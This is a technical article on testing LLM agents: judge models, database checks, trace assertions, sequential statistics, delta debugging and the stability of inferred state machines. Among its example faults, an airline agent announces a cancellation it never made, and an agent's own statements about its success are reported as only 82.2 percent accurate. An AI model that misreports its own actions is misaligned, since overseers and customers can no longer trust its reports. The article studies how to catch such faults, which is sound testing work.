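AgentEval's judge, a language model that took no part in the conversation, compares the finished transcript with the test's criteria and returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". For the stale yes, one criterion could be that the agent cancels only if it has just asked for confirmation. The transcript contains all the evidence for this, since it shows the agent listing the bookings, the customer writing "yes", and the agent announcing a cancellation. A judge can also catch false statements. In one of AgentEval's tests, the airline agent quoted $100 for two bags that were within the customer's free allowance.

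If a tool refunds $8,000 instead of $80 and the agent writes only "Your refund is on its way", the transcript is the same as in a correct session. A judge reading only the transcript cannot tell the two sessions apart, however capable its model is. The tester could ask the agent afterwards how much it refunded, but that works only if the agent looks up the amount and the record is accurate.

The criteria may also be wrong, because AgentEval copies expected values from its exploratory sessions. If the agent quoted a wrong price in one of those sessions, that price becomes the expected value, and the agent will fail the test once someone fixes the error.

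Lin and colleagues tested how well the judge detects faults by planting some. They took transcripts of tests that the agent had passed and edited one reply in each to contain a wrong value or skip a check. They also made faulty copies of the agents and ran the related tests on each copy. Each copy had a change to either one policy rule or the data that one tool returned or wrote. The table gives the average number of faults detected over three readings of each transcript and five runs of each test.

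| Domain | Edited transcripts | Agents with an altered rule | Agents with an altered tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 19.7 of 22 | 6.4 of 8 | 4.8 of 8 |
| Retail | 18.3 of 23 | 7.8 of 8 | 3.4 of 8 |
| Telecom | 18.7 of 22 | 7.8 of 8 | 5.6 of 8 |
| Banking | 17.7 of 22 | 6.0 of 8 | 3.2 of 5 |
| Total | 74.3 of 89 | 28.0 of 32 | 17.0 of 29 |

The altered tools were hardest to detect, especially in retail. The retail agent often worked out the right value from the rest of the conversation and ignored the wrong one, so the judge passed it. At other times the agent noticed a problem and transferred the customer to a human, which the judge recorded as inconclusive. A tester should probably expect all these rates to be lower in practice, because Lin and colleagues planted only faults that could show up in the transcript and that the test's criteria covered, which excluded faults such as a silent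 wrong refund.

To identify real faults, a second language model, the auditor, reviewed the judge's verdicts with access to the source code, the database and the tool calls. It labelled 69 functional runs, which repeat ordinary workflows, and 81 boundary runs as revealing a real fault. Lin and colleagues checked these by hand and confirmed 43 of the 69 and 43 of the 81, so even with this access, the auditor was wrong about 38 percent of the functional runs and 47 percent of the boundary runs. They had chosen the auditor's model because it agreed closely with an expert on which documented functions 26 tests covered, which is a different and probably easier task than identifying faults.

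The unconfirmed runs also affect the judge's false-alarm rate, which Lin and colleagues report as 3 to 7 percent for boundary tests. Those rates imply about 35 false alarms over the five repetitions. If the 38 unconfirmed boundary runs were false alarms too, the overall rate would roughly double, to about 9 percent, and just over a third of the failed boundary runs would contain a real fault. Reviewing every failed run would still be manageable in a fifty-test round, but at that rate a "fail" from the judge is only a reason to look at the session.

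### Comparing the database before and after

A tester who can read the database can compare its final contents with the correct ones, as τ-bench does. In the test where the customer withdraws her request, nothing should change, so any difference is a failure. This check catches the silent refund of $8,000, and it also catches an agent that announces a cancellation without making it.

The final database does not show the order of events, however. If the agent cancels the booking, then asks for confirmation, and the customer agrees, the database still ends up as it should. It also does not record what the agent said, so checking it would miss the banking agent that read out a customer's stored card details without changing any data.

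Somebody also has to supply the correct final state. A benchmark task comes with one, but a session mutated by a fuzzer does not. The check is therefore easiest to use with mutations whose correct outcome is obvious, such as withdrawing a request or removing a user ID.

Two databases can also differ for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated world of apps for testing agents. In one pair of runs, the same call returned matching responses but changed database rows differently, so a transcript would not have revealed the difference. It disappeared when they gave both runs the same random numbers.

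In the same experiment, printed text varied more than data. With the original settings, 42 of the 71 runs matched in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. When Liu and Lu compared only the database changes and test results, the difference between the two settings fell from 26 runs to four, with one run unresolved.

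### Rules over tool calls

A rule can check the order of events, which the final database doesn't record. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) record each turn as a trace, a log of every significant operation, such as a tool call or model call. They then write assertions, statements that must hold for the trace, and an ordinary test framework checks them after every change to the agent.

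For the airline agent, a rule might read:

*If the agent calls `cancel_reservation` for a booking, its previous reply must have asked to confirm that cancellation, and the customer's latest message must agree to it.*

The normal session I, C, Y satisfies this rule. The stale-yes session I, C, I, Y breaks it because the agent's last reply before the yes was a list of bookings. An agent also breaks the rule if it cancels before asking or after a no.

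Checking this rule requires the conversation as well as the tool log. A program or language model has to recognise the request for confirmation and the customer's agreement, and it may mislabel either. A rule such as "look up the reservation before cancelling it" involves only tool calls, so a program can check it exactly.

The rule is also a little too strict. Suppose the agent asks for confirmation, the customer asks how long the refund will take, the agent answers, and she writes "fine, cancel that one". The agent may reasonably go ahead, but the rule counts this as a failure. If the tester relaxes the rule to accept any earlier request for confirmation, the stale "yes" passes too. It would be better to accept an earlier request only when the customer's message names the action again, which a bare "yes" does not do.

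Kohl and colleagues also replace the language model with prepared replies, so a test runs the same way every time. If the stale yes comes from a flag the harness fails to clear, a tester can script the model's part of I, C, I and assert that no cancellation is pending afterwards. A scripted model cannot reveal a fault in how the real model interprets the conversation.

### Comparison with correct sessions

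Sharma and colleagues avoid writing rules by learning the required steps from two to ten correct runs. Their agents operate a computer through its screen, so a state is a screenshot. The method, which they published in May 2026, has four steps:

1. Turn each correct run into a chain of states and merge the states that match. Measures of image similarity settle the clear cases. A language model decides the rest, such as two screens that differ only in a timestamp.
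2. Find the dominators in the merged graph. State d dominates state s if every path from the start to s passes through d.
3. Trace back from each successful end state through its dominators. These are the essential states. A loading screen that appears in only some runs drops out.
4. Pass a new run if it contains all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right one. Extra states in between do not matter.

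When the airline agent cancels a booking correctly, the essential activities are listing the bookings (L), requesting confirmation (R) and canceling the booking (X). A session that goes straight from L to X fails because R is missing. The stale yes produces L, R, L, X. This session is also faulty, but it passes because it contains L, R and X in the right order, and the method allows extra steps so that it can accept harmless detours.

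Having few examples can cause the opposite error. If 80 percent of correct runs include an optional step, there is a 51 percent chance that three examples all include it. The method would then treat the step as essential and fail every correct run without it.

In the case study, the model built from three runs correctly classified all 25 test runs as passing or failing. Sharma and colleagues report that the agent's own statements about its success were 82.2 percent accurate. That figure cannot come from these 25 runs alone, because 20 correct answers would be 80 percent and 21 would be 84 percent. The method was weaker at finding the cause of a failure. A missing software extension caused 11 of the 14 failures, and the agent's own errors caused the other three. The method correctly attributed eight of the extension failures but only one of the agent errors.

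The table compares the four oracles on five failures. The rules here cover tool calls and labelled messages.

| Failure | Judge reading the chat | Database comparison | Written rules | Correct sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale yes | detects it | detects it if the tester knows that the booking should remain | detect it | miss it |
| Cancels silently, then asks and gets a yes | misses it | misses it | detect it | detect it only if the steps include tool calls |
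| Refunds $8,000 instead of $80 without stating the amount | misses it | detects it | detect it if a rule compares the amounts | miss it |
| Announces a cancellation it never made | misses it | detects it | detect it if a rule requires the call | detect it only if the steps include tool calls |
| Quotes a wrong baggage fee | detects it if the criteria include the right fee | misses it | miss it | miss it |

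A developer with access to the logs would do best to start with rules for irreversible actions, add database checks where the correct outcome is obvious, and use a judge for what the agent says.

### Failures that occur only sometimes

An agent may skip the confirmation in one session out of twenty, so a single pass is weak evidence that it is correct. *AgentAssay* bases its verdict on n repetitions of a test. If a share p̂ of them pass, the true pass rate probably lies in the Wilson interval:

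(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The tester chooses a minimum acceptable pass rate, such as 85 percent. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above that rate, "fail" if all of it is below, and "inconclusive" otherwise. If 45 of 50 runs pass, the interval is about 79 to 96 percent, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive at 90 of 100, but at 180 of 200 the lower end just reaches 85 percent and the verdict is "pass".

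To compare two releases, suppose the old one fails 5 percent of the time and the tester wants to notice if the new one fails 15 percent of the time. The number of runs needed for each release is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, 0.95 and 0.85. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.645. For a 10 percent chance of missing a real decline, z₂ is 1.282. This gives

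n = 8.56 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 ≈ 150

The tester therefore needs 150 runs of each release, but can reuse stored results for the old one. At the pace of AgentEval's airline round, 150 sessions take about two hours, so running all fifty boundary tests 150 times each would take more than four days.

An unreliable judge increases the number of runs needed. Suppose it misses 15 percent of failures and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of correct sessions, roughly in line with AgentEval's results. The releases then appear to fail 9 and 17 percent of the time. This shrinks the gap from ten percentage points to eight, and the same formula now gives about 300 runs for each release.

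A sequential test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It keeps a running score, which here is the logarithm of how many times more likely the results are under a 15 percent failure rate than under a 5 percent rate. Each failure adds 1.10 to the score and each pass subtracts 0.11. With the same error limits, the tester accepts the agent when the score falls to −2.25 and rejects it when the score reaches 2.89. The tester would therefore accept an agent that passes its first 21 runs and reject one that fails its first three. On average, the test needs about 40 runs if the true failure rate is 5 percent and about 35 if it is 15 percent. Part of this saving comes from comparing the agent with a fixed standard instead of a second set of measurements, since a fixed-size test against that standard would need only about 67 runs.

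*AgentAssay* reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78 percent. The pass rate was 100 percent for every model and scenario in its experiments, so they show how quickly the test accepts a working agent, not how well it detects a worse one. The paper also compares "fingerprints" of each run, which summarise features such as length and tool use. This comparison detected changes in behaviour 86 percent of the time, but a change in behaviour is not necessarily a failure.

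Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If fifty independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 92 percent. *AgentAssay* corrects for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

One confirmed violation is enough to report a fault when the agent takes an action such as cancelling a booking without permission. The tester then repeats the run to measure how often the violation happens and to check the repair. An acceptable failure rate is a poor standard for such actions, because an agent that cancels bookings without permission in one session out of twenty would still pass if the required success rate were 85 percent. It makes sense for tasks such as sorting support tickets, where some mistakes are expected.

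### Shortening a failing session

A fuzzer may find a fault in a long session where most turns are irrelevant. Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt introduced, removes the irrelevant turns automatically. It splits the failing input into parts and tests each part alone and the input without that part. If a smaller version still fails, the algorithm continues from there. If none does, it tries smaller parts. It stops when removing any single element makes the failure disappear. The result is called 1-minimal, though a shorter failing input may still exist.

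Suppose the stale yes first appears in a session with six messages: a greeting, I, a baggage question, C, I and Y. Neither half fails on its own. The tester can remove the greeting and the baggage question, and the remaining session of I, C, I, Y still fails. Removing any of these four messages makes the failure disappear. Without the second I, for example, the agent still cancels the booking, but correctly. The oracle must therefore judge each shortened session afresh and not merely check whether a cancellation took place.

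This procedure assumes that a session either fails every time it is run or never fails. If the agent acts on the stale yes in only 60 percent of sessions, a single run without the greeting will pass 40 percent of the time, and the algorithm will wrongly keep the greeting. With one run for each of the two irrelevant messages, the chance of correctly removing both is only 36 percent. Running each candidate up to five times, and stopping at the first failure, reduces the chance of wrongly keeping a message to about 1 percent per message.

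If the tester accepts any failure while shortening a session, it may keep a shortened session that fails for a different reason than the original. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, address both this problem and flakiness in tests of elevators and a small robot. They run the original test repeatedly, group the failures by similarity and take the most common group as the target. They then run each shortened test 30 times. One statistical test checks that the target failure is not significantly rarer than in the original test, and another checks that its characteristics are similar.

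Thirty runs per candidate take a long time, so they also developed a version that needs fewer. It runs each candidate once and, if the target failure appears, provisionally accepts the candidate and continues shortening. It does the 30 runs only when a candidate passes or when the search is finished, and returns to an earlier candidate if the failure has become too rare. This version had a lower median running time in all nine scenarios, though the difference was statistically significant in only three. It generally shortened the tests at least as much as the original did.

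The shortened tests also reproduced the failure more often than the originals. Valle and colleagues suggest that this is because a run can take a different course at every extra step. The same may hold for conversations, since removing a turn leaves one fewer reply that can vary. But if the agent fails because the conversation is long, removing turns will make the failure rarer. The 30-run check should then stop the algorithm from removing too many.

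*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shortens a coding agent's failed run by replaying subsets of its recorded steps, which cut the median run from 129 steps to 8. The replay repeats the agent's actions without asking the model to choose them again, which removes a large source of variation. It can identify the commands that caused the failure, but not the user messages that led the agent to issue them. Having a language model read the full record is a poor substitute. When Wang and colleagues planted a faulty step, a model named that step or a neighbouring one only 57.3 percent of the time.

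Their system counts a fault as repaired only if the repaired agent passes the test twice. Two passes are good evidence of a repair if the agent used to fail the task nearly every time. But an agent that skipped the confirmation in only one session out of ten would pass twice 81 percent of the time without any repair. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate has fallen below 10 percent, the tester would need 29 passes in a row.

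A shortened session can then become a permanent regression test. *Chronicle* (2026) replays a recorded failure by running some components live and using recorded responses for the rest. When every response came from the record, six recorded failures played back identically in 20 repetitions, with no model calls. For the uncleared flag, the tester would run the harness live and take the model's replies from the record, so one run would be enough to check the repair. If the fault is in the model's own judgement, the model has to run live, and the tester has to repeat the session.

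## Do inferred states stay stable enough to guide the search?

An agent that varies from run to run makes the search less reliable as well as the verdict. A fuzzer uses its state machine as a map, and it wastes tests when a stored route no longer leads where the map shows. The stability of the map depends on four separate questions:

- Does the same route reach the same state again?
- Do new sessions produce the same machine?
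- Does the current state predict what comes next, or does earlier history still matter?
- Does the machine survive a change of model, prompt or tools?

A machine can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a directly-follows graph may come out the same every time even though each of its nodes covers several different conditions of the agent.

### Does the same route reach the same state?

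In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models the same 19 office tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs. A typical task was to find a contact's address and email her. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so they added no variation. All runs used a temperature of 1.0, the default at most providers. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word.

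Two of the measures matter for replaying a route. Tool sequence similarity compares the lists of tool names from two runs. It equals 1 − d/n, where d is the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other and n is the length of the longer list. Argument consistency is the share of argument values that match at the same step in two runs.

| Model | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Different tool sequences in ten runs |
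|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

The averages were 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. The final replies matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time, so a fuzzer that compared raw text would almost never recognise a revisited state.

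The similarity of 0.87 measures how closely the tool calls in different runs match, not how often a replay works. If one run makes three tool calls and another skips one of them, they score 0.67. If the airline agent skips the request for confirmation, the score is still 1.00, because asking the customer a question is not a tool call. The number of different sequences is more useful to a tester, but two sequences in ten runs could mean a split of nine to one or five to five. The tasks were also single requests rather than conversations with a customer.

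Underspecified requests, such as "Get me ready for the investor call", produced less consistent tool sequences than clear ones, with a similarity of 0.79 compared with 0.89. This suggests that a tester should make the messages on a route as precise as possible, including the user ID, the booking code and the reason for cancelling.

Sixty percent of the runs that diverged did so in the first two steps, so Yagubyan recommends monitoring only the first two tool calls. But the runs were short, averaging three calls even on the hard tasks, so the first two steps made up most of a run. A fuzzer that follows a longer route has to check the end of that route.

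Unstable routes may also be worth testing for their own sake. Model-task combinations with a similarity of at least 0.90 gave correct results 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 61.2 percent for the rest. A hard task could cause both the variation and the errors, so this comparison does not show that the unusual runs within one task are the ones that fail.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied much longer runs, in which agents tried to fix reported bugs in open-source software. They tested three models with two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. Each combination attempted every task ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the model's recommended temperature (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2), for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each setup, the best and worst of the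 ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Those scores understate the variation a fuzzer would face, because averaging over 500 tasks hides most of it. On R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the tasks in a typical attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent every time, so about 37 percent of the tasks had both successes and failures.

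If every task had the same 34.4 percent chance of success, the agent would solve about 0.5 percent of them in all five attempts. The actual figure is much higher because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally. Routes probably differ in the same way, so a tester needs an arrival rate for each route instead of one average for the agent.

### Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

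Even at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the token with the highest probability, the same input can give different outputs. Computing those probabilities requires adding many numbers, and the computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

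A server does many of these additions in parallel, in an order that can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests are in the same batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one is ranked higher, and the model then continues from a different text.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same task, a change to the web framework Django. The outputs were identical for 93 tokens, then one run wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

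Setting the temperature to 0 only delayed the point where runs split. The median first difference moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B. Scores varied at least as much as at the recommended temperatures.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well the agent works. DeepSWE-preview's average score on nano-agent fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, but Devstral-2's hardly changed. A tester who uses temperature 0 to make routes more stable may be testing an agent that behaves differently from the one customers use.

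Rewording prompts adds more variation. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of different answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0, the ratio was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, or about seven and three different answers in 30 runs. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning raised the ratios to 0.57 and 0.27. Many of these answers may have differed only in wording, but the increase is a reason for caution with adaptive simulated users, which reword the route's messages in every session.

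### What unreliable steps do to a route

A route works only if every step on it works. If pᵢ is the chance that step i leads to the expected state once all the earlier steps have worked, the chance of arriving is

P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

Ten steps at 95 percent each give 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so the fuzzer reaches its target only about 60 percent of the time.

| Reliability of each step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
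|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

In a round of fifty tests on the ten-step route, about twenty would never reach the target state. If the tester counts those sessions as passes, the results will look better than they are. Suppose the agent has a fault that appears in one in ten of the sessions that reach the state. If every session arrives, 29 tests have a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault. If only 60 percent arrive, that chance falls to 83 percent, and the tester needs 49 tests to bring it back to 95 percent.

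Estimating a route's success rate from the average success rate of its steps can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half of the wordings for a route work perfectly and the other half work 90 percent of the time at each step. The average is 95 percent per step, which predicts a 60 percent success rate over ten steps, but the actual rate is 67 percent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which presents a method for building reliability models from agent runs, includes a general proof of this effect for repeated trials that share a hidden condition. The simplest solution is to replay the whole route and count the arrivals. However, nine arrivals in ten replays are compatible with a true rate from about 60 to 98 percent, so ten replays are enough to separate good routes from bad ones but little more.

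The problem is manageable for short workflows. The airline agent needs only two messages to reach S2, where it waits for the customer to confirm. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, that route works about nine times in ten. Long routes fail much more often, so snapshots are the better choice for them where the tester can take them.

Reaching the right label also doesn't guarantee that the agent is in the right state. The faulty airline agent, for example, gives the same list of bookings whether or not a cancellation is pending. A further message can distinguish these two states, but it may also change the state, so the tester has to send it in a separate session or to a copy of the agent.

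### Does new data give the same machine?

A transition that occurs in a share p of sessions is missing from a log of n sessions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a transition that occurs in 5 percent of sessions, a tester needs 59 sessions. AgentEval's standard exploration has only twelve sessions, which would include such a transition 46 percent of the time. If two testers each ran twelve random sessions with the same agent, about half the time only one of their graphs would include the transition.

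A tester who wants the whole machine has to see every transition. Cho and colleagues prove a bound for this. If the machine has r transitions, each occurring in at least a share p of sessions, the chance that at least one is missing is no more than r·e^(−pN) after N independent sessions. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

For SWE-agent, the coding agent in their study, they use r = 51, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which gives about 693 sessions. The table shows the results of the same formula for more common transitions, alongside the number of sessions needed to see one particular transition, both at 95 percent confidence.

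| Share of sessions with the transition | Sessions to see one transition | Sessions to see all 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 35 |
| 10% | 29 | 70 |
| 5% | 59 | 139 |
| 1% | 299 | 693 |

Sessions in a real log are not fully independent, and Cho and colleagues found that this raises the number of sessions needed by about 11 percent on average, to roughly 770 for SWE-agent. The bound also covers only transitions at least as common as the chosen p, so it does not cover an unconfirmed cancellation that happens once in a thousand sessions.

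Their own algorithm needs still more data, because the bound guarantees only that each transition appears in the log at least once, and the algorithm usually deletes a transition that appears only once. Requiring every transition to appear in two different sessions raises the 693 to about 920.

Cho and colleagues also split each dataset at random five times and got the same number of states every time. They present this as evidence of stability, but each activity has one state, so samples with the same activities must have the same number of states. The result does show that no activity was rare enough for a sample to miss it. It doesn't show whether the transitions were the same, or whether different conditions of the agent share an activity.

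The machines had a stable core. For SWE-agent, the cycle of searching, editing and running code was in place after 80 sessions, and after 240 the machine covered 99 percent of the steps in new sessions. But rare commands kept adding states until about 1,200 sessions. A fuzzer that favours new states would keep spending effort on these rare states long after the main workflow had settled.

Small exploration logs are much less stable. A tester can measure this with the bootstrap, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses to estimate uncertainty. The tester draws whole sessions at random from the log, with replacement, until the new log has as many sessions as the old one, then recomputes the machine. In a log of twelve sessions, a transition that occurred in only one of them is missing from about 35 percent of the redrawn logs. At least 48 of the 54 transitions in one of AgentEval's airline graphs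 had occurred only once, so a redrawn log would lack about 17 or more of them on average. A transition's absence from such a graph is therefore very weak evidence that the agent cannot make it.

### Does the state predict what comes next?

A state machine is most useful if the current state contains everything from the session's past that affects what is likely to happen next. For a machine with probabilities, this is the Markov property.

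TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, tests this assumption. It groups the steps of recorded runs into states, fits a Markov chain that ends in success or failure, and accepts the chain only if it passes two checks.

One check compares the chain with a second-order model, which predicts the next step from the last two states instead of one. A second-order model always fits the recorded runs at least as well, but it has more parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) weighs the better fit against the added complexity:

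ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two models' log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model fits the runs, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. A positive result favours the simpler chain.

The other check, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the distribution of step counts in successful runs with the one the chain predicts. It rejects the chain if the two differ significantly.

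The airline agent provides an example of the AIC check. Take a log of thirty sessions with ten copies each of the three used earlier, in which the agent lists the bookings (L), requests confirmation (R), cancels (X) or says "already cancelled" (A). Among the L steps with a recorded continuation, R follows 40 times and A ten times. If the model considers only L, these 50 continuations have a log-likelihood of

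40·ln(0.8) + 10·ln(0.2) ≈ −25.0

If the model also uses the step before L, it predicts every continuation correctly, because A always follows L after a cancellation and R always follows it otherwise. The log-likelihood is then 0. The model needs a separate probability for each of the three possible earlier steps (the start, R and X), which adds two parameters. ΔAIC is therefore about −50 + 4 = −46, a clear rejection of treating L as one state. The tester should split L into at least two states.

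*Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports that TraceToChain accepted a Markov chain for all seven agent frameworks studied. However, the runs were simulated from Markov chains modelled on published data about the frameworks, so the test recovered a property built into the data. In a stricter test, TraceToChain fitted each chain to 200 simulated runs and predicted the results of 200 others. It again accepted all seven chains, and its predictions of the share of runs that would succeed within a given number of steps were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. The paper acknowledges that none of this shows that real agent traces are Markov.

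The simulations show that the AIC check is necessary. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of the 15 sets of runs simulated from a second-order process, while the AIC check rejected all of them. An agent's history can change what it does in a state without noticeably changing how long successful runs take.

Some evidence from recorded agent sessions suggests that an agent's next activity depends on earlier activities in ways the inferred state doesn't capture. Cho and colleagues predicted the next activity from their machine's current state and compared the results with those of a small neural network (an LSTM) that can use up to 50 earlier activities. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

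| Dataset | Machine, current state only | LSTM with history |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| τ²-bench retail | 72.6% | 80.7% |
| τ²-bench telecom | 61.8% | 81.2% |
| SWE-agent | 65.7% | 85.0% |

On these datasets the network was right 8 to 19 percentage points more often than the machine, so the machine's states leave out useful information. The exact gaps are uncertain because the figures come from two separate experiments. On a fifth dataset, SWE-smith, the machine reportedly predicted every activity correctly. Cho and colleagues measured substantial uncertainty about the next activity there, which is hard to reconcile with perfect prediction, so the two experiments may have encoded the sessions differently.

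They also used the last two activities to predict whether a session would fail. The average AUROC fell by 0.021, probably because each pair of activities has fewer examples than each single activity. History may still be relevant to a fuzzer, since predicting failure is a different task from telling states apart.

These tests measure whether history affects what happens next in the whole conversation, including what the customer writes, but a fuzzer should test only the agent. If customers who have changed their minds once behave differently afterwards, a test may reject the chain even though the agent is consistent. To find out whether the agent's state differs, the tester has to send the same message after two different routes and compare the replies.

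### Does the machine survive a change of model, prompt or tools?

The three τ²-bench datasets contain sessions from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini on identical tasks. Cho and colleagues built one machine per dataset, and each replayed every model's sessions with a fitness of 1.000. When they built a separate machine for each model, the machines shared 80 to 92 percent of their transitions. They conclude that the shape of the machine depends more on the harness than on the model.

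The perfect fitness is weak evidence for that, because each combined machine was built from the sessions of all four models. The machine includes even transitions that only one model makes, so it can follow that model's sessions too.

They also report a better test, in which they built a machine from one model's sessions and replayed the other models' sessions on it. The average fitness was 0.962 for airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so most of the machine carried over. But the share of sessions with an unknown step can be larger than the 3.8 percent shortfall in airline fitness. If replay stops at the first unknown step, and that step comes on average halfway through a session, about 7.6 percent of airline sessions contain one. A tester would most want to see those sessions, because in them the new model did something the old one had not.

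Some of the shared backbone also comes from the format of the log. A tool's result always follows the call to that tool, and the customer always writes next after the agent messages her. Any model in the same harness will produce these transitions.

The signs of failure carried over between models less well than the transitions did. On the airline dataset, a predictor trained and tested on the same model had an average AUROC of 0.926. When Cho and colleagues tested it on a different model, the average fell to 0.773, and the weakest pair of models scored 0.56, close to guessing. States that tend to precede failures in one model may therefore not be risky in another.

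A route's reliability also depends on the model. In Yagubyan's runs, Llama 3.3 70B used twice as many different tool sequences per task as GPT-4.1, with the same tools and prompt. A stored route may therefore be dependable with one model but not with another, even if their maps are similar.

A change of harness can have a much larger effect. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 on the same tasks and at the same temperature in their two harnesses, and it solved 63.5 percent with nano-agent and 34.9 percent with R2E-Gym. These figures measure task success, not the stability of states, and replacing the whole harness is a bigger change than editing a prompt. Still, after a difference this large, a tester could not expect the old arrival rates to hold.

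Smaller updates affect the machine in more predictable ways. A new tool adds a symbol to the alphabet, and a renamed tool breaks every stored route that uses the old name. A new policy can remove a state. For example, if the airline stopped asking for confirmation on refundable tickets, the usual route to S2 would fail for those bookings, and the fuzzer would record an immediate cancellation, which would now be correct behavior.

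All these studies tested models from 2024 or 2025, so their results may not hold for current models. More capable models are not always more consistent. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4.1-mini scored slightly higher than the larger GPT-4.1 on tool sequences and clearly higher on arguments. Testers therefore have to measure stability on the agent they are testing.

### Working rules for an unstable map

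Inferred states are stable enough to suggest where a test should start, if the route to the state is short and the fuzzer checks which state it reached. They are much less reliable as estimates of what the agent usually does, or as evidence that it never does something.

The fuzzer should check that a session has reached its target state before mutating. A session that misses its target counts as inconclusive, not as a pass. If a route often fails, the fuzzer should try a shorter route or more precise wording, and save some of the failed replays for inspection.

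An inferred state machine should include counts and intervals for its transitions, since an edge marked "67 percent" could mean two out of three or 40 out of 60. The 95 percent interval runs from about 21 to 94 percent in the first case and from 54 to 77 percent in the second. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, who developed the monitoring system ProbGuard, report one transition in their household example as 31 out of 184, or 16.85 percent.

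The raw counts are especially important if the tester also uses smoothing, which adds a small amount to each count so that unseen transitions do not get a probability of zero. With the formula in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* and a machine of 18 states, a transition that occurred three times out of three gets an estimated probability of only 17 percent, because with so little data the smoothing affects the estimate more than the agent's behavior does.

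The tester should split an inferred state if the agent's later behavior depends on the route it took to get there. To check this, the tester sends the same message after each route and repeats the comparison, because a single difference may be chance. Suppose a customer's "yes" never cancels the booking when she has only given her ID, but cancels it in 60 percent of sessions when she has given her ID, asked to cancel, and given her ID again. Five repetitions of the second route then have a 99 percent chance of showing the cancellation at least once. If it appears, the tester should split only that state, because splitting every state by its last two activities would leave too few observations of each state in a small log. Where possible, the new states should record what differs, such as whether the agent is waiting for a confirmation, because several routes can lead to the same condition.

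The tester should record the model version, temperature, prompt, tools and list of labels used to produce each machine. When any of these changes, the tester should first replay each stored route about ten times. A route that still worked 95 percent of the time would succeed six or fewer times out of ten in only about one in a thousand such checks, so a result that low means the route needs relearning. A repair to one tool may leave most workflows intact, but a change to the policy or the model calls for new exploration of the whole agent, since the policy is part of the model's input on every call and either change could affect any workflow.
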